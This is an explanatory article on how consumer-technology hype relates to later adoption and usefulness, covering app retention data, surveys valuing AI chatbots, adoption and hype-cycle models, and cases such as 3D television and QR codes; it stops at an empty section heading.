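# Hype and lasting usefulness in consumer technology, from camera filters to generative AI

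## What hype, adoption and usefulness mean and how each is measured

Consumer technologies are the devices, apps and online services that people use for their own purposes. Hype is a burst of public attention and high expectations, whether or not those expectations prove right. Many consumer technologies arrive with it, including camera filters, cryptocurrencies and generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request). Some hyped products become part of daily life, some disappear, and some stay in use for a purpose that was never advertised.

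Arguments about whether a technology was "just hype" tend to confuse attention, trial, retention and usefulness. Attention is how much people search for, read about and talk about a product. Trial is a first use, download, sign-up or purchase. Retention is the share of those who try a product that still use it after a stated time, such as 30 days. Usefulness is the benefit users get, measured by what they achieve, save or would pay. A product can do very well on one and badly on the others, so it matters which one a given number measures.

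### Attention, trial and retention

Researchers usually measure attention by counting news stories or searches. The common source for search data is Google Trends, a free service that charts interest in a topic over time. Google takes a sample of searches, divides those on the topic by all searches in the same place and period, and scales the result from 0 to 100. The score is relative, so two products can each reach 100 on their own charts even if far more people searched for one than for the other. Google warns that a spike shows only that many people seem to be searching for a topic, for some unspecified reason, and not that the topic is popular. A decline is also ambiguous, since people stop searching for an app when they lose interest in it, but also when they have it on their phone and no longer need to look for it.

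Downloads are the usual measure of trial, but they are a poor guide to whether people keep using an app. In *Sovereignty of the People*, Sigg, Lagerspetz and colleagues (2016) tracked app use on 339,842 Android devices between June 2012 and July 2015. They defined retention on day *d* as the percentage of users who continue to use an app *d* days after first opening it. Across all apps, retention was only 36% after one day and below 30% after a week. For the 100 most popular apps, it was 68% after a day and more than 50% after a week. Apps with more users retained them somewhat better, but the rank correlation was only about 0.2 on the first day and 0.17 after a week, where 1 would be a perfect match. The team excluded anyone who had opened the app in the last week of the study, which left out some of the most loyal users and probably made the losses look larger than they were.

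Retention figures for 30 days are much lower. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024), a study of an AI tool that suggests code, cites average 30-day retention of 4.13% for iPhone apps and 2.59% for Android apps. The coding tool retained 13.66% of its users. Different definitions of retention may explain part of the gap between these figures and the weekly ones. Sigg and colleagues counted a person as a user from the first time they opened an app to the last, so someone who opened it every other Sunday still counted in between. A measure that counts only people who return on day 30 will usually miss that person.

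Short windows undervalue some products for a similar reason. In the Android data, use of GasBuddy, an app that compares fuel prices, dropped after the first day and then spiked every two weeks and every month. People opened Google Translate when they needed a translation. These patterns look poor on a seven-day retention chart, but they don't suggest that people had given up on the apps.

An app with far fewer installs than another can still end up with more users, but it has to be unusually good at keeping them. Suppose one app gets 10 million installs and keeps 5% of the people who try it, which leaves 500,000 users. Another gets 1 million installs and keeps 60%, which leaves 600,000. The 5% is realistic, and slightly generous by the 30-day averages above. The 60% would be exceptional. Sigg and colleagues found that, among Android apps with at least 1,000 users, only 3% kept three quarters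 of their users for even one week.

Companies more often publish weekly or monthly users than retention, and these totals mix newcomers with people who stayed. If an app attracts a million new people every week and all of them leave after seven days, its weekly total stays at a million until newcomers stop coming, then collapses. Seeing this in advance requires following cohorts, which are groups of users who started in the same period. *The Lifecycles of Apps in a Social Ecosystem* (2015) treats recruiting users and keeping them separately, and maps the date of each person's first login against the date of their last. A successful publicity push appears on this map as a band of people who arrived together, and their last logins show how long they stayed.

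### Usefulness, fun and habit

Retention measures whether people return to a product, but not how much they benefit from it. For tools that help with a task, researchers can time people with and without the tool and compare the quality of the results. For other products, they usually measure benefit in money, but the price is a poor guide when the product is free. Economists therefore try to estimate consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what it costs them.

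With a product people already have, it makes more sense to ask what they would accept to give it up. Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni, in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, did this with Facebook. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, put the same kind of question to 1,908 American users of AI chatbots in March 2026. Each person saw one sum, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500, and said whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange. Nobody had to name a price. The researchers fitted the yes and no answers to a curve:

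Pr(accept *p* dollars) = Λ(α + β ln *p*)

Here Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the data determine α and β. The median value, exp(−α/β), is the sum that half of users would accept. The mean is the area, from zero to the $500 cap, under the curve that gives the share of users who would refuse each sum.

The median user would give up every AI chatbot for a month for about $11, but a minority would want hundreds of dollars, which raises the mean to $124.50. The median is more useful for describing the typical user, and the mean for estimating the total value to all users. The mean also depends on the $500 cap, since 12% of respondents refused even that amount. All of the answers are hypothetical.

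The number of users can also rise while the average value per user falls. Later survey results on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* page indicate that average value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, but the total surplus grew because more people used generative AI tools.

Different measures of usefulness only partly match. *LifeVal* (2026) ranks everyday activities by what people would pay for AI help with them, and compares the ranking with household spending, the wages of people who do such work for a living, and the feelings people report during the activity. The match was moderate, with an R² of about 0.4, leaving about 60% of the variation unexplained.

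If usefulness means benefit to the user, entertainment has to count, even for a product people mostly play with. Someone who spends ten minutes laughing at a face filter got what they wanted, and a researcher can ask how much money they would accept to give it up, just as with a spreadsheet. Leaving out fun would also class radio and television as failures. Hall's *Innovation and Diffusion* (2004) reviews a comparison of European countries in which the best predictor of how fast a household product spread was whether it was an appliance or a device for entertainment or information. The entertainment and information devices spread faster. In the United States, the clothes washer took over 40 years to go from a quarter of households to three quarters, while the video cassette recorder took less than 10. Hall notes that the European comparison did not control for prices, so cost may explain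 some of the difference.

People also don't always benefit from what they use a lot. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, with real money at stake. TikTok users wanted $55 on average to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept using the app. By the standard measure, TikTok is therefore worth a good deal to them. But the same group would have paid $24 on average to have it deactivated for all participating students at their university, themselves included. Many were on the app because the others were, and would have preferred that it did not exist. For comparison, only 5% of respondents wanted a world without Maps, an app with no social side.

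The students are not representative of all users, and the size of the effect may well differ elsewhere. But the problem with the method is more general. The journal version, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), explains that standard estimates of consumer surplus take everyone else's use as given. The chatbot survey asked people to give up only their own access, so it could not detect a trap of this kind even if one existed.

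Habit is the other complication. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports on a 2020 field experiment with around 2,000 American adults. Participants who were paid $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use reduced it by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using it 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit. Other participants got a tool for setting their own daily limits. Using the results from both groups, the researchers estimated that problems of self-control accounted for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. Minutes of use therefore overstate the benefit, but the researchers are explicit that people can overuse a product and still get substantial value from it.

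### The S-curve and the hype cycle

Two well-known curves describe how technologies develop over time, and people often confuse them.

The S-curve plots adoption over time. Few people take up a new product at first, then many do, and then growth slows as fewer people are left to adopt it. In Hall's example, electric motors supplied about 4% of horsepower in American manufacturing in 1898, and their share levelled off at around 90% some four decades later. Different explanations produce the same S-shape. One is that people differ in how much they stand to gain from the product, and adopt it as the price falls. Another is that they hear about it from each other, as in the Bass model, a standard tool in marketing.

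The curve has two limits that matter for consumer apps. It describes innovations that succeeded, but more commonly an innovation does not spread and the line stays flat, as Dearing points out in *Diffusion of innovations*. Also, when the S-curve counts everyone who has ever adopted an innovation, it cannot fall, however many people quit. That mattered little for factory motors. Hall argues that people rarely abandon a new technology, because they have already paid the cost of switching to it, and treats fads such as the hula hoop as exceptions. That reason hardly applies to a free app, which costs almost nothing to install.

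The hype cycle plots something else. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, introduced it in a January 1995 report called *When to Leap on the Hype Cycle*. According to the entry for the term in Word Spy, an online dictionary of new words, Fenn built on earlier work by Howard Fosdick, who had coined "hype curve". It has five phases:

1. Technology trigger (now "innovation trigger" on Gartner's website): a breakthrough or public demonstration attracts the press, often before a usable product exists.
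2. Peak of inflated expectations: publicity brings some successes and many more failures.
3. Trough of disillusionment: the product falls short of what people expected, and the press moves on.
4. Slope of enlightenment: users work out what the technology is good for, and suppliers improve it.
5. Plateau of productivity: mainstream adoption takes off.

Fenn wrote for companies deciding when to buy, and advised them to look early at technologies that could have a high impact and to wait on those offering small improvements. The advice was not a forecast for phone apps, and systematic tests against many technologies came later.

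*Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) labels the hype cycle's vertical axis "visibility". In its account, the peak comes when almost nobody has adopted the technology, adoption is still below 5% of the potential market in the trough, and it reaches about 30% at the start of the plateau. So expectations can collapse while the number of users grows. Once a technology has millions of users, the hype typically disappears. On this model, one should expect search interest in a successful technology to fall while its usage rises.

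The meaning of "visibility", the curve's vertical axis, shifts somewhat along the curve. Linden and Fenn attribute the first rise in visibility mainly to media speculation and the second mainly to better performance and growing adoption. Gartner's analysts placed technologies on the curve by consensus, giving more weight to hype in the early phases and less in the later ones. Visibility on the slope of enlightenment is therefore partly a measure of use, and search counts alone cannot confirm or refute the whole curve.

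### Three questions the evidence can answer

Whether hype says anything about lasting use is really three questions, and they need different evidence.

Testing whether more hype predicts more lasting use requires comparing products that got little hype with products that got a lot. Lists of famous flops don't help because they leave out the products that flopped unnoticed, and there are many of those. Roughly 40% of the apps in the Android data never gained more than a handful of users. Some technologies also succeed with little hype. Linden and Fenn cite text messaging and instant messaging as examples.

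Testing whether a fall in hype predicts a fall in use means comparing attention and use for the same product over time. Weekly usage totals can mislead because fading publicity may stop new users from arriving while existing users carry on as before. Distinguishing a loss of new users from a loss of existing ones requires tracking cohorts, or groups of people who started using the product at the same time.

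To judge whether a technology's eventual uses match the promised ones, one needs to know what sellers and the press said at the start. Linden and Fenn observe that a technology's audience may change from the one originally intended, or shrink to a niche, as they thought virtual reality's had by 2003. A technology can also disappear as a product because other products absorb its function. That still counts as lasting use if people regularly use the function after the attention has gone, even if they no longer know it by its old name.

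## Models of how enthusiasm can rise and fall on its own

In several mathematical models, enthusiasm for a product rises and falls even though the product doesn't change. If these models describe the real world well, how excited people are about a product is a poor guide to how much it will be used later. Many sociologists of technology think instead that excitement brings in the money and people that make a product useful.

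### The Bass model

Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, set out the standard model of adoption in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). In the model, people adopt a product because of influences such as advertising, whose strength doesn't depend on how many people already own the product, and influences such as word of mouth, which get stronger as the number of owners grows. Bass tested the model on historical data for eleven consumer durables, and it predicted the size and timing of peak sales well.

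Let *F* be the share of the eventual market that has already adopted. The chance that a remaining non-adopter adopts now is *p* + *qF* per unit of time, where *p* is the strength of the outside influences and *q* the strength of imitation. Only the remaining share, 1 − *F*, can still adopt, so the rate of new adoptions is

d*F*/d*t* = (1 − *F*)(*p* + *qF*)

As *F* grows, each non-adopter becomes more likely to adopt, but fewer non-adopters remain. The adoption rate is the product of that likelihood and the share of non-adopters, *p* + (*q* − *p*)*F* − *qF*², which is a parabola in *F*. If *q* is larger than *p*, the rate peaks when *F* = ½(1 − *p*/*q*). *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models of this type, also gives the time of the peak, ln(*q*/*p*)/(*p* + *q*).

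With *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38 a year, new adoptions peak after about 6.2 years, when 46% of the market has adopted. The whole path looks like this:

| Years since launch | Share who have adopted | New adoptions per year, as a share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 15% | 7.4% |
| 6.2 | 46% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 81% | 6.3% |
| 15 | 97% | 1.1% |

Between the peak and year 10, new adoptions fall by more than 40% while the number of adopters rises by three quarters. First downloads would follow the right-hand column, and searches might too. The market is filling up, but someone watching only those figures would think the technology was in decline.

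In the Bass model, publicity works through *p*, and so changes how soon people adopt. The model takes the size of the market, usually written *m*, as fixed. If a publicity campaign doubles *p* to 0.06, the peak arrives after 4.2 years instead of 6.2, but the same number of people adopt in the end. Early sales are not much help in estimating *m*, since the estimate tends to grow as later data come in, according to *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*.

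If *p* is larger than *q*, new adoptions peak on the first day and then fall. *The Bass Model*, a marketing technical note by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, gives blockbuster films as the example. It adds that sellers may choose such a launch for reasons that have little to do with quality. Building up marketing gradually may be wise when a seller expects good word of mouth. If bad word of mouth is likely, it may be better to advertise heavily at the start so that people try the product before the news spreads, which means a huge launch can reflect worry as well as confidence.

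Lilien and colleagues warn that forecasts built on earlier products tend to be too favourable, because the data come mostly from successes. A good fit also does not prove that people imitate each other. Peres, Muller and Mahajan (2010), in *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models*, note that falling prices can produce the S-curve without any social influence if incomes follow a lopsided (log-normal) distribution.

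### Adding people who quit

Nobody in the Bass model ever stops using the product, which is a serious omission for apps and online services.

Libai, Muller and Peres (2009), in *The Diffusion of Services*, compare a new service to a leaking bucket, with users flowing in and out at the same time. They add a quitting rate, δ, and assume that only people who stay spread good word of mouth. Writing *x* for current users as a share of the potential market, their equation becomes

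d*x*/d*t* = (1 − *x*)(*p* + *q*(1 − δ)*x*) − δ*x*

Use now levels off when people quit as fast as they join. With the same *p* and *q* as before, it levels off at 87% of the market if 5% of users quit each year, 57% if 16% quit, and 8% if 50% quit. The number of people who might ever try the product is the same in all three cases. Libai and colleagues calculated that American online banking would gain about 8.9 million subscribers by cutting the share of subscribers it lost each year from 16% to 5%.

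"The market" can mean the number of people who will ever try a service or the number using it once growth stops. These numbers are equal only if nobody quits. Enthusiasm gets people to try a product, but it may be a poor guide to δ, the rate at which they quit.

The outcome also depends on whether people who leave can come back. Libai and colleagues let them return on the same terms as newcomers, so use climbs to its ceiling and stays there. Their model can therefore produce a disappointing plateau but no collapse. If everyone who leaves is instead lost for good, use eventually falls to zero, whatever the other numbers are. Libai and colleagues reject this version because it conflicts with evidence on services. In online banking, for example, some disappointed early users came back once the service was easier to use and could do more. However, the version without returns may be more accurate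 for a novelty that people have tired of.

### Information cascades

In the Bass model, each adopter makes others more likely to adopt, whether or not that adopter knew anything about the product. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that a crowd can go badly wrong even when everyone in it treats other people's choices as evidence and weighs that evidence properly.

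Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and people decide one after another whether to adopt it. Each person has a private signal that is right two-thirds of the time, perhaps from a quick look at the product. They also see what everyone before them chose, but not the signals behind those choices. When the evidence is evenly balanced, they decide by tossing a coin.

If the product is bad, the first person, who has only the private signal to go on, adopts with probability 1/3. If the first person adopts, the second also adopts after either a misleading signal (probability 1/3) or a correct signal and a coin toss that comes up for adopting (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3), for a total of 2/3. The chance that both adopt is therefore 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. By the same reasoning, the chance that both reject the product is 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9.

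If the first two people adopt a product, the third adopts it too, whatever their private signal. Two adoptions in a row are 2.5 times as likely for a good product as for a bad one (5/9 against 2/9), while a bad signal is only twice as likely for a bad product as for a good one. The fourth person learns nothing from the third's choice, which would have been the same either way, and so also adopts regardless of their own signal. Everyone afterwards is in the same position, and this is called an information cascade.

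In the remaining 2/9 of cases, the first two people choose differently. Their choices cancel out, so the process starts again with the third person. The probability *w* that the crowd ends up copying the wrong choice therefore satisfies *w* = 2/9 + (2/9)*w*, which gives *w* = 2/7, or about 29%.

A person who ignored everybody else would be wrong 33% of the time, so the crowd does barely better than one individual. If a hundred people could pool their signals and go with the majority, they would almost never be wrong. But once the cascade begins, people's choices no longer reveal their signals, so a million adopters may be no better evidence of quality than the first two.

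For the same reason, cascades are fragile. Suppose somebody publishes a negative review that is exactly as reliable as one private signal. However many people have already adopted the product, the odds in its favour drop from 2.5 to 1.25. The next person with a bad signal will reject it, and people start using their own judgement again. A small piece of news can therefore end a large boom, even if the product hasn't changed.

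Luck matters more in a cascade than in the Bass model, because the first few chance events can determine the outcome however many people follow. Langrené and colleagues describe a version of the Bass model in which each adoption is a random event. As the population grows, the random variations average out and the path of adoption converges on the ordinary Bass curve.

The cascade model assumes that people see only what others chose, not how those choices turned out. This is an important limit for consumer technology, where anyone can install a free app, find it dull and say so the same evening. Cascades are more plausible where quality takes a long time to show, such as when people order an expensive gadget before its release or invest in a company with no finished product. They may explain why so many people try a product, but not why they keep using it.

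Cascades may also help explain a dip that sometimes interrupts sales. In this pattern, which Peres and colleagues call a saddle, sales reach an early peak, fall substantially for some time, and then rise above that peak. On one account, a small shock such as a minor recession lowers sales, and people take the lower sales as bad news about the product. Alternatively, the market may consist of two groups that adopt at very different speeds and hardly talk to each other, so sales to the first group fall before sales to the second pick up. Changes in the technology can also cause a saddle, but neither explanation requires such a change.

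### Models that produce a hype cycle

A saddle in sales looks a lot like Gartner's hype cycle. The hype cycle can be read as the sum of two curves, a burst of expectations that rises and falls and an S-curve of technical maturity that rises more slowly. On this reading, people's expectations cause the peak, and the maturing technology causes the recovery. But *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) points out that researchers have worked out very little about how the hype curve and the adoption curve affect each other. Only some of the formal models require the technology to improve at all.

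In *Hype Cycle Dynamics*, Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler (2018) model the mood of investors, who follow experts, and deliberately leave out technical maturity. The experts' judgements go into a common pool, and the more judgements it holds, the more attractive the technology looks. Each judgement starts out enthusiastic but turns sceptical if it stays in the pool longer than a time *T*, because by then enough flaws have come to light. Experts review the oldest judgement first, replacing it with a fresh one if it is still enthusiastic and discarding it if it has turned sceptical.

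While the pool is small, experts review every judgement before time *T* has passed, so none leave and the pool grows as new ones arrive. The wait for review grows with the pool. If experts review μ judgements a week, the wait reaches *T* when the pool contains about *T*μ of them. After that, a long run of judgements turns sceptical while still in the queue, and nobody finds out until the experts reach them. The pool shows no sign of this at first and then empties quickly. If *T* is 20 weeks, experts review 10 judgements a week and one new judgement arrives each week, the pool takes nearly four years to reach about 200 and then shrinks by nine a week.

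If scepticism always grows with time, as the model assumes, a delay can turn gradual doubts into a sudden loss of confidence. The equations contain no variable for how good the technology is, so enthusiasm for an excellent product would collapse in the same way as enthusiasm for a useless one. Hashemi and colleagues do not fit the model to data from any real technology. They also take a single cycle from a process that would otherwise repeat indefinitely, so a recovery in their model would be the start of another wave of enthusiasm rather than a plateau of productive use.

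Even in such a simple model, it is hard to know when the peak has passed. Hashemi and colleagues work out how an investor could detect the turn from noisy data, and find that detecting it earlier unavoidably means accepting more false alarms.

*Modeling Hype*, a 2026 simulation study, includes changes in the technology itself. In the model, people adjust their expectations to the performance they perceive, with a delay, and media coverage amplifies those expectations. Adoption leads to reinvestment, which improves the technology, though the gains shrink as it nears its limit. In preliminary simulations, expectations overshoot, adoption slows temporarily after performance disappoints, and a recovery follows as the technology improves. How deep the slump is and when it comes depend strongly on how responsive the media are, how slowly expectations adjust and how fast the technology improves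 with experience. The researchers had not yet calibrated the model with evidence from industry, so the simulations show that this chain of causes could produce a hype cycle, but not how often it does.

Akiyama, Long and Yoshida argue in *Mirage of maturity* (*Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, 2026) that social dynamics alone can generate the whole hype curve, including the recovery, regardless of whether the technology matures or spreads. If so, a second rise in interest is no better evidence of usefulness than the first. Someone who sees interest recover would still have to check whether the technology works better than before and whether more people use it.

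These models produce similar curves from quite different causes, so attention can rise, fall and recover whether or not the technology improves.

### Hype as a cause of usefulness

In Bass's terms, hype can change when people adopt a product in models where only opinion changes. The opposing view is that hype can also bring in money to improve the product, which raises *m*, the number of people for whom the product is worth having, and lowers δ, the rate at which they quit.

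*The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) draws on the sociology of expectations, which studies how promises about a technology affect its development. The paper starts from the fact that most of the hype curve comes before adoption has properly begun. At that stage there is hardly any performance to measure, so investors and developers have to act on what they expect. Shared expectations also give people who have never met a common reference point, so a chip maker, a software developer and a regulator can prepare for the same product before it exists.

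Shi and Herniman draw on a study by Alkemade and Suurs of several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008. The study found signs of hype in all three fuel technologies it covered, and expectations helped steer the search for solutions. Expectations can also fall for reasons outside the technology, such as a competing innovation or a change in financial markets, and support for the technology may then decline too.

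Van Lente, one of the founders of this line of research, described the process as a cycle of promises and requirements. A general promise attracts interest, and funders and users turn it into specific demands. They then judge progress against those demands, and the promise strengthens, weakens or disappears. Hype that goes through this process creates obligations that somebody has to meet. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) compared hype around internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and found that the three cases differed in how high enthusiasm rose, how far it fell and how long the episode lasted.

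In *After Hype* (2026), Pollock and Williams describe hype as part of the infrastructure that organises the digital economy. They propose a field called "Hype Studies" to examine what hype does in each case without assuming that it is true or false.

Hype could also make itself come true for consumer products that become more useful as more people have them. Peres and colleagues give the example of the fax machine, which is of no use to somebody whose contacts don't own one. People wait for each other to join, so growth is slow until enough of them have. Publicity that persuades many people to join in the same month could get a product past this point, whereas the same number arriving over five years would have given up one by one. The hype would then have made the product more useful, although the TikTok experiment shows that people can join because others have and still wish the product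 did not exist.

Hype can also misdirect resources. In the 1980s, industrial robots dominated public discussion of factory automation. Programmable logic controllers, the plain electronic boxes that run machinery, were less photogenic and got far less attention, but arguably had more impact. If money follows attention, the hyped technology may improve at the expense of a more useful one.

Investment does not always follow excitement, either. According to Libai and colleagues, banks spent heavily on online banking in the late 1990s partly because they realised the poor quality of the early service was driving customers away. Earlier enthusiasm may have attracted those customers, but the banks learned what to fix by losing them.

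### How to tell the two views apart

Good products may attract attention, money and users because they are good. Hyped technologies could therefore attract more investment and end up with more users even if hype had no effect of its own, so this correlation alone would not show that hype caused either.

A better test would compare products that were equally good at launch but received different amounts of attention for some accidental reason. For example, a television presenter might mention one of two similar budgeting apps. If hype only changes timing, the lucky app gets a large first cohort, but people who join either app two years later should be equally likely to stay and benefit equally. If hype helps to create usefulness, the lucky app should attract more money and developers, then improve more on a fixed set of tasks, and then keep more of its new users. The improvement has to come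 after the extra investment, because otherwise the investment could not have caused it.

Within a single technology, the recovery is the most useful period for distinguishing these explanations. If attention returns while performance and use stay flat, social dynamics are the better explanation. If performance improves first, and retention and attention follow, the pattern fits the feedback in *Modeling Hype*, although one would still have to show that the earlier hype funded the improvement.

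Retention alone could be misleading in this test. People who sign up at the height of a craze are often just curious, while those who arrive later may have a definite need, so later users might stay longer even if the app hadn't changed. Researchers would need to compare people with similar needs, or randomly assign people to the old or new version. They would also have to look at rivals that received no attention. If the hyped app improved only because developers left a better one to work on it, hype would have helped that app without making consumers better off.

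## How often hype led to lasting use across many technologies

Several quite different models can produce a hype cycle, but none can establish how often one happens. That requires listing technologies, following each one for years, and counting how many rise, crash and recover. The few people who have tried this used lists with serious faults, but their results suggest that only a minority of technologies complete the cycle. Separate research on first names, dog breeds and clothing brands finds that things that catch on quickly also tend to fade quickly, though it is much less clear that this holds for tools.

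### Gartner's case for the curve

Fenn called the hype cycle "an observation" in remarks reproduced in Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022); she did not derive it from a data set. She said that people get carried away, then discover that the technology is harder than they thought, and a backlash lasts "until somebody gets it right, often Apple". Fosdick's earlier version had no numbers behind it either, according to David Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrencies who objects to the way their promoters use the curve. But Fosdick wanted to help readers tell technologies with a future from those without one, while Gerard complains that Gartner's curve shows only one outcome, in which the technology succeeds.

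Gartner defends the chart as an aid to timing. McAvey and Cushing, two of its analysts, present it as a way for companies to avoid adopting a technology too early, giving up on it too soon, adopting it too late or hanging on to it too long. Resnick, Dawson and colleagues, also at Gartner, say technologies usually take three to five years to move along the curve and accept that some fall off it. Gartner labels technologies it expects to fail "obsolete before plateau".

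A few failures therefore don't refute the hype cycle as Gartner now describes it. But advice against giving up too soon is worth following only if a good share of disappointing technologies recover, so the recovery rate matters even to someone who treats the curve as a rough guide.

### Counting the recoveries

In an early check, *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) examined 46 energy technologies in Gartner's charts for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009. For tidal power, photovoltaic panels and a process that turns coal into gas before burning it, they also counted news articles to measure visibility and search requests to measure public interest. After this comparison, they strongly criticised Gartner's approach. They wanted an explicit mathematical model so that analysts could calculate a technology's position instead of agreeing on one.

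Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, also looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own records and found that the records did not fit the model consistently. They suggested looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within ordinary life-cycle models, without assuming that a technology must go through all of them. Their paper used the same 46 technologies and the same test cases, so it adds little independent evidence. Seven years is also a short time in an industry where a power station can take that long to plan and build.

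*8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), by the venture capitalist Michael Mullany, looked back at Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies. Mullany had found no useful earlier review of them. More than 200 technologies had appeared on the charts. Only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, appeared early and then moved through the phases of the hype cycle more or less in order. More than 50 appeared in a single year and never again. Gartner had also failed to spot most of the period's important technologies early in their adoption.

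The technologies on Gartner's first hype cycle chart, from 1995, had varied outcomes. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became so common that people rarely remark on it now. Emergent computing disappeared from public view. Speech recognition looked almost ready but took decades longer to mature. Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles* sums up how Gartner's predictions held up as "Not that well".

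Mullany, whom Gerard quotes, says that the typical technology doesn't follow the curve, and that the curve seems familiar because of how people remember. They recall their past predictions as more accurate than they were, and they remember the technologies that survived because they still see them every day. The curve is also memorable because a crash followed by a triumph makes a good story.

In August 2024, The Economist traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated that perhaps a fifth go from innovation to excitement, then despondency, then widespread adoption. Of the technologies that slump after the early excitement, it estimated that six in ten never recover. Many other technologies became widely used without a slump. Gartner had placed generative AI past the peak of inflated expectations in June 2024, as 404 Media's *generative ai hype cycle is hitting trough of disillusionment*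 reported.

These estimates fit together if about half of the technologies enter the trough. Out of 100, 50 would slump, and 20 of those would recover while 30 would not. The remaining 50 would include technologies that spread steadily and others that never got far. (This assumes that every technology that recovers goes on to wide use.)

Even if The Economist's two estimates are exactly right, they don't show whether a boom and a crash are good or bad signs. That depends on how many of the 50 technologies that didn't slump ended up in wide use. If 20 did, a technology had a 40% chance of lasting success whether or not it slumped. If 35 did, the chance was 70% without a slump, so a slump was a bad sign.

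### Why the shares are uncertain

The result of a count like this depends on who drew up the list. In *The hype cycle* (Bicheno, 2010), Fenn explains that Gartner's emerging technologies chart features particularly hyped technologies, along with less familiar ones that the company believes could have a significant impact. According to Boughton, Gartner covered 1,800 technologies and trends in 75 reports in 2010. The best-known chart was therefore a small selection, and it mostly leaves out products that nobody noticed.

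Technologies that disappear from Gartner's charts are also hard to classify. A technology may vanish because it failed, got a new name, or became too ordinary to count as emerging, or because Gartner split it into narrower topics. Suppose 40 out of 200 technologies, or 20%, completed the cycle. If a researcher excludes 50 that appeared only once, since there is too little to follow, the share rises to 27%. Counting any of those 50 that succeeded under other names would raise it further.

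The lists also mix products that companies buy with products that people buy for themselves. The 2010 chart had private cloud computing, which corporate IT departments buy, near the same peak as 3D televisions. A company that has signed a contract and trained its staff may keep using a disappointing system for years, while someone who dislikes an app can delete it the same evening, but can also come back to it in a minute. The pooled figure of six in ten failures therefore doesn't show whether the recovery rate for consumer products is higher or lower.

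Researchers have no agreed way to measure expectations. Steinert and Leifer used news stories and searches, while Mullany relied on where Gartner had placed each technology on its hype cycle. McAvey and Cushing call the hype cycle "an objective map", but analysts place technologies on it by judgement. A technology with no peak on the charts may have had one that the analysts missed, so Mullany's findings depend on Gartner's record-keeping as well as on the technologies. Researchers also have no agreed threshold for success, so a product that 5% of people use every day could count as a failed mass product or a healthy niche one.

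For all these reasons, I would not put weight on the difference between a fifth and, say, a third.

 The errors would have to be very large, however, to turn a fifth into a majority.

### A failure, a return and a quiet success

3D television was hyped but did not find lasting use. CIO's *3d tvs top hype cycle* (2010) reported that 3D sets and the 4G wireless standard were nearing Gartner's peak of inflated expectations, with tablets and internet television close behind. The film *Avatar* had just filled cinemas, and manufacturers hoped people would want the same effect at home. According to the market research firm NPD, 3D sets accounted for 23% of American spending on televisions in 2012, 16% in 2015 and 8% in 2016. Samsung dropped the feature in 2016, and LG and Sony followed in 2017.

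Even 23% is too high a measure of interest, because manufacturers built 3D into many of their better sets and buyers got it whether they wanted it or not. The BBC's viewing figures are a better measure. About 1.5 million British households had a 3D set, and roughly half of them watched the opening ceremony of the 2012 Olympics in 3D, but only about 5% watched the Queen's Christmas message in 3D that year. People were willing to try 3D for a special occasion, but few made a habit of it, and the BBC suspended its 3D programmes in 2013.

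Tablets were near the same peak on that chart, and by 2021 about half of American adults owned one, according to the Pew Research Center. Internet television and 4G also became common. Nothing on the chart in 2010 indicated that 3D television would be the one to disappear.

QR codes, the square barcodes that a phone can read, declined and came back. The Japanese company Denso Wave developed them in 1994 to track car parts. Advertisers began using them around 2010, and the measurement firm comScore found that 14 million Americans, or 6.2% of mobile users, scanned one in June 2011. Most people had to install an app to scan them, and the codes often led only to an advertisement. Marketers lost interest, and the codes became something of a joke.

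Apple built a QR code scanner into the iPhone's camera in 2017, and in 2020 the pandemic gave restaurants a reason to replace printed menus with codes. The research firm eMarketer estimated that 83.4 million Americans scanned codes with their smartphones in 2022. That is about six times comScore's 2011 figure, but the 2011 figure covers a single month, so the comparison exaggerates the growth. The code itself had hardly changed, but it became useful because phones got better at reading it and businesses found something people needed to scan. The later uses, such as menus and payments, were also more practical than most of the advertising campaigns that had made QR codes famous.

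Gerard points out that smartphones appeared on Gartner's slope of enlightenment in 2006 without having appeared at the peak. Their absence from the peak reflects Gartner's chart more than public excitement, since the first iPhone caused a sensation in 2007. Pew found that 35% of American adults owned a smartphone in 2011 and 81% in 2019.

Linden and Fenn also list text messaging as a technology that succeeded with little hype, and it is a better example. Customers on networks using GSM, then the main standard for digital mobile phones, sent an average of 0.4 messages a month in 1995 and 35 a month by the end of 2000.

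### Whether fast popularity fades fast

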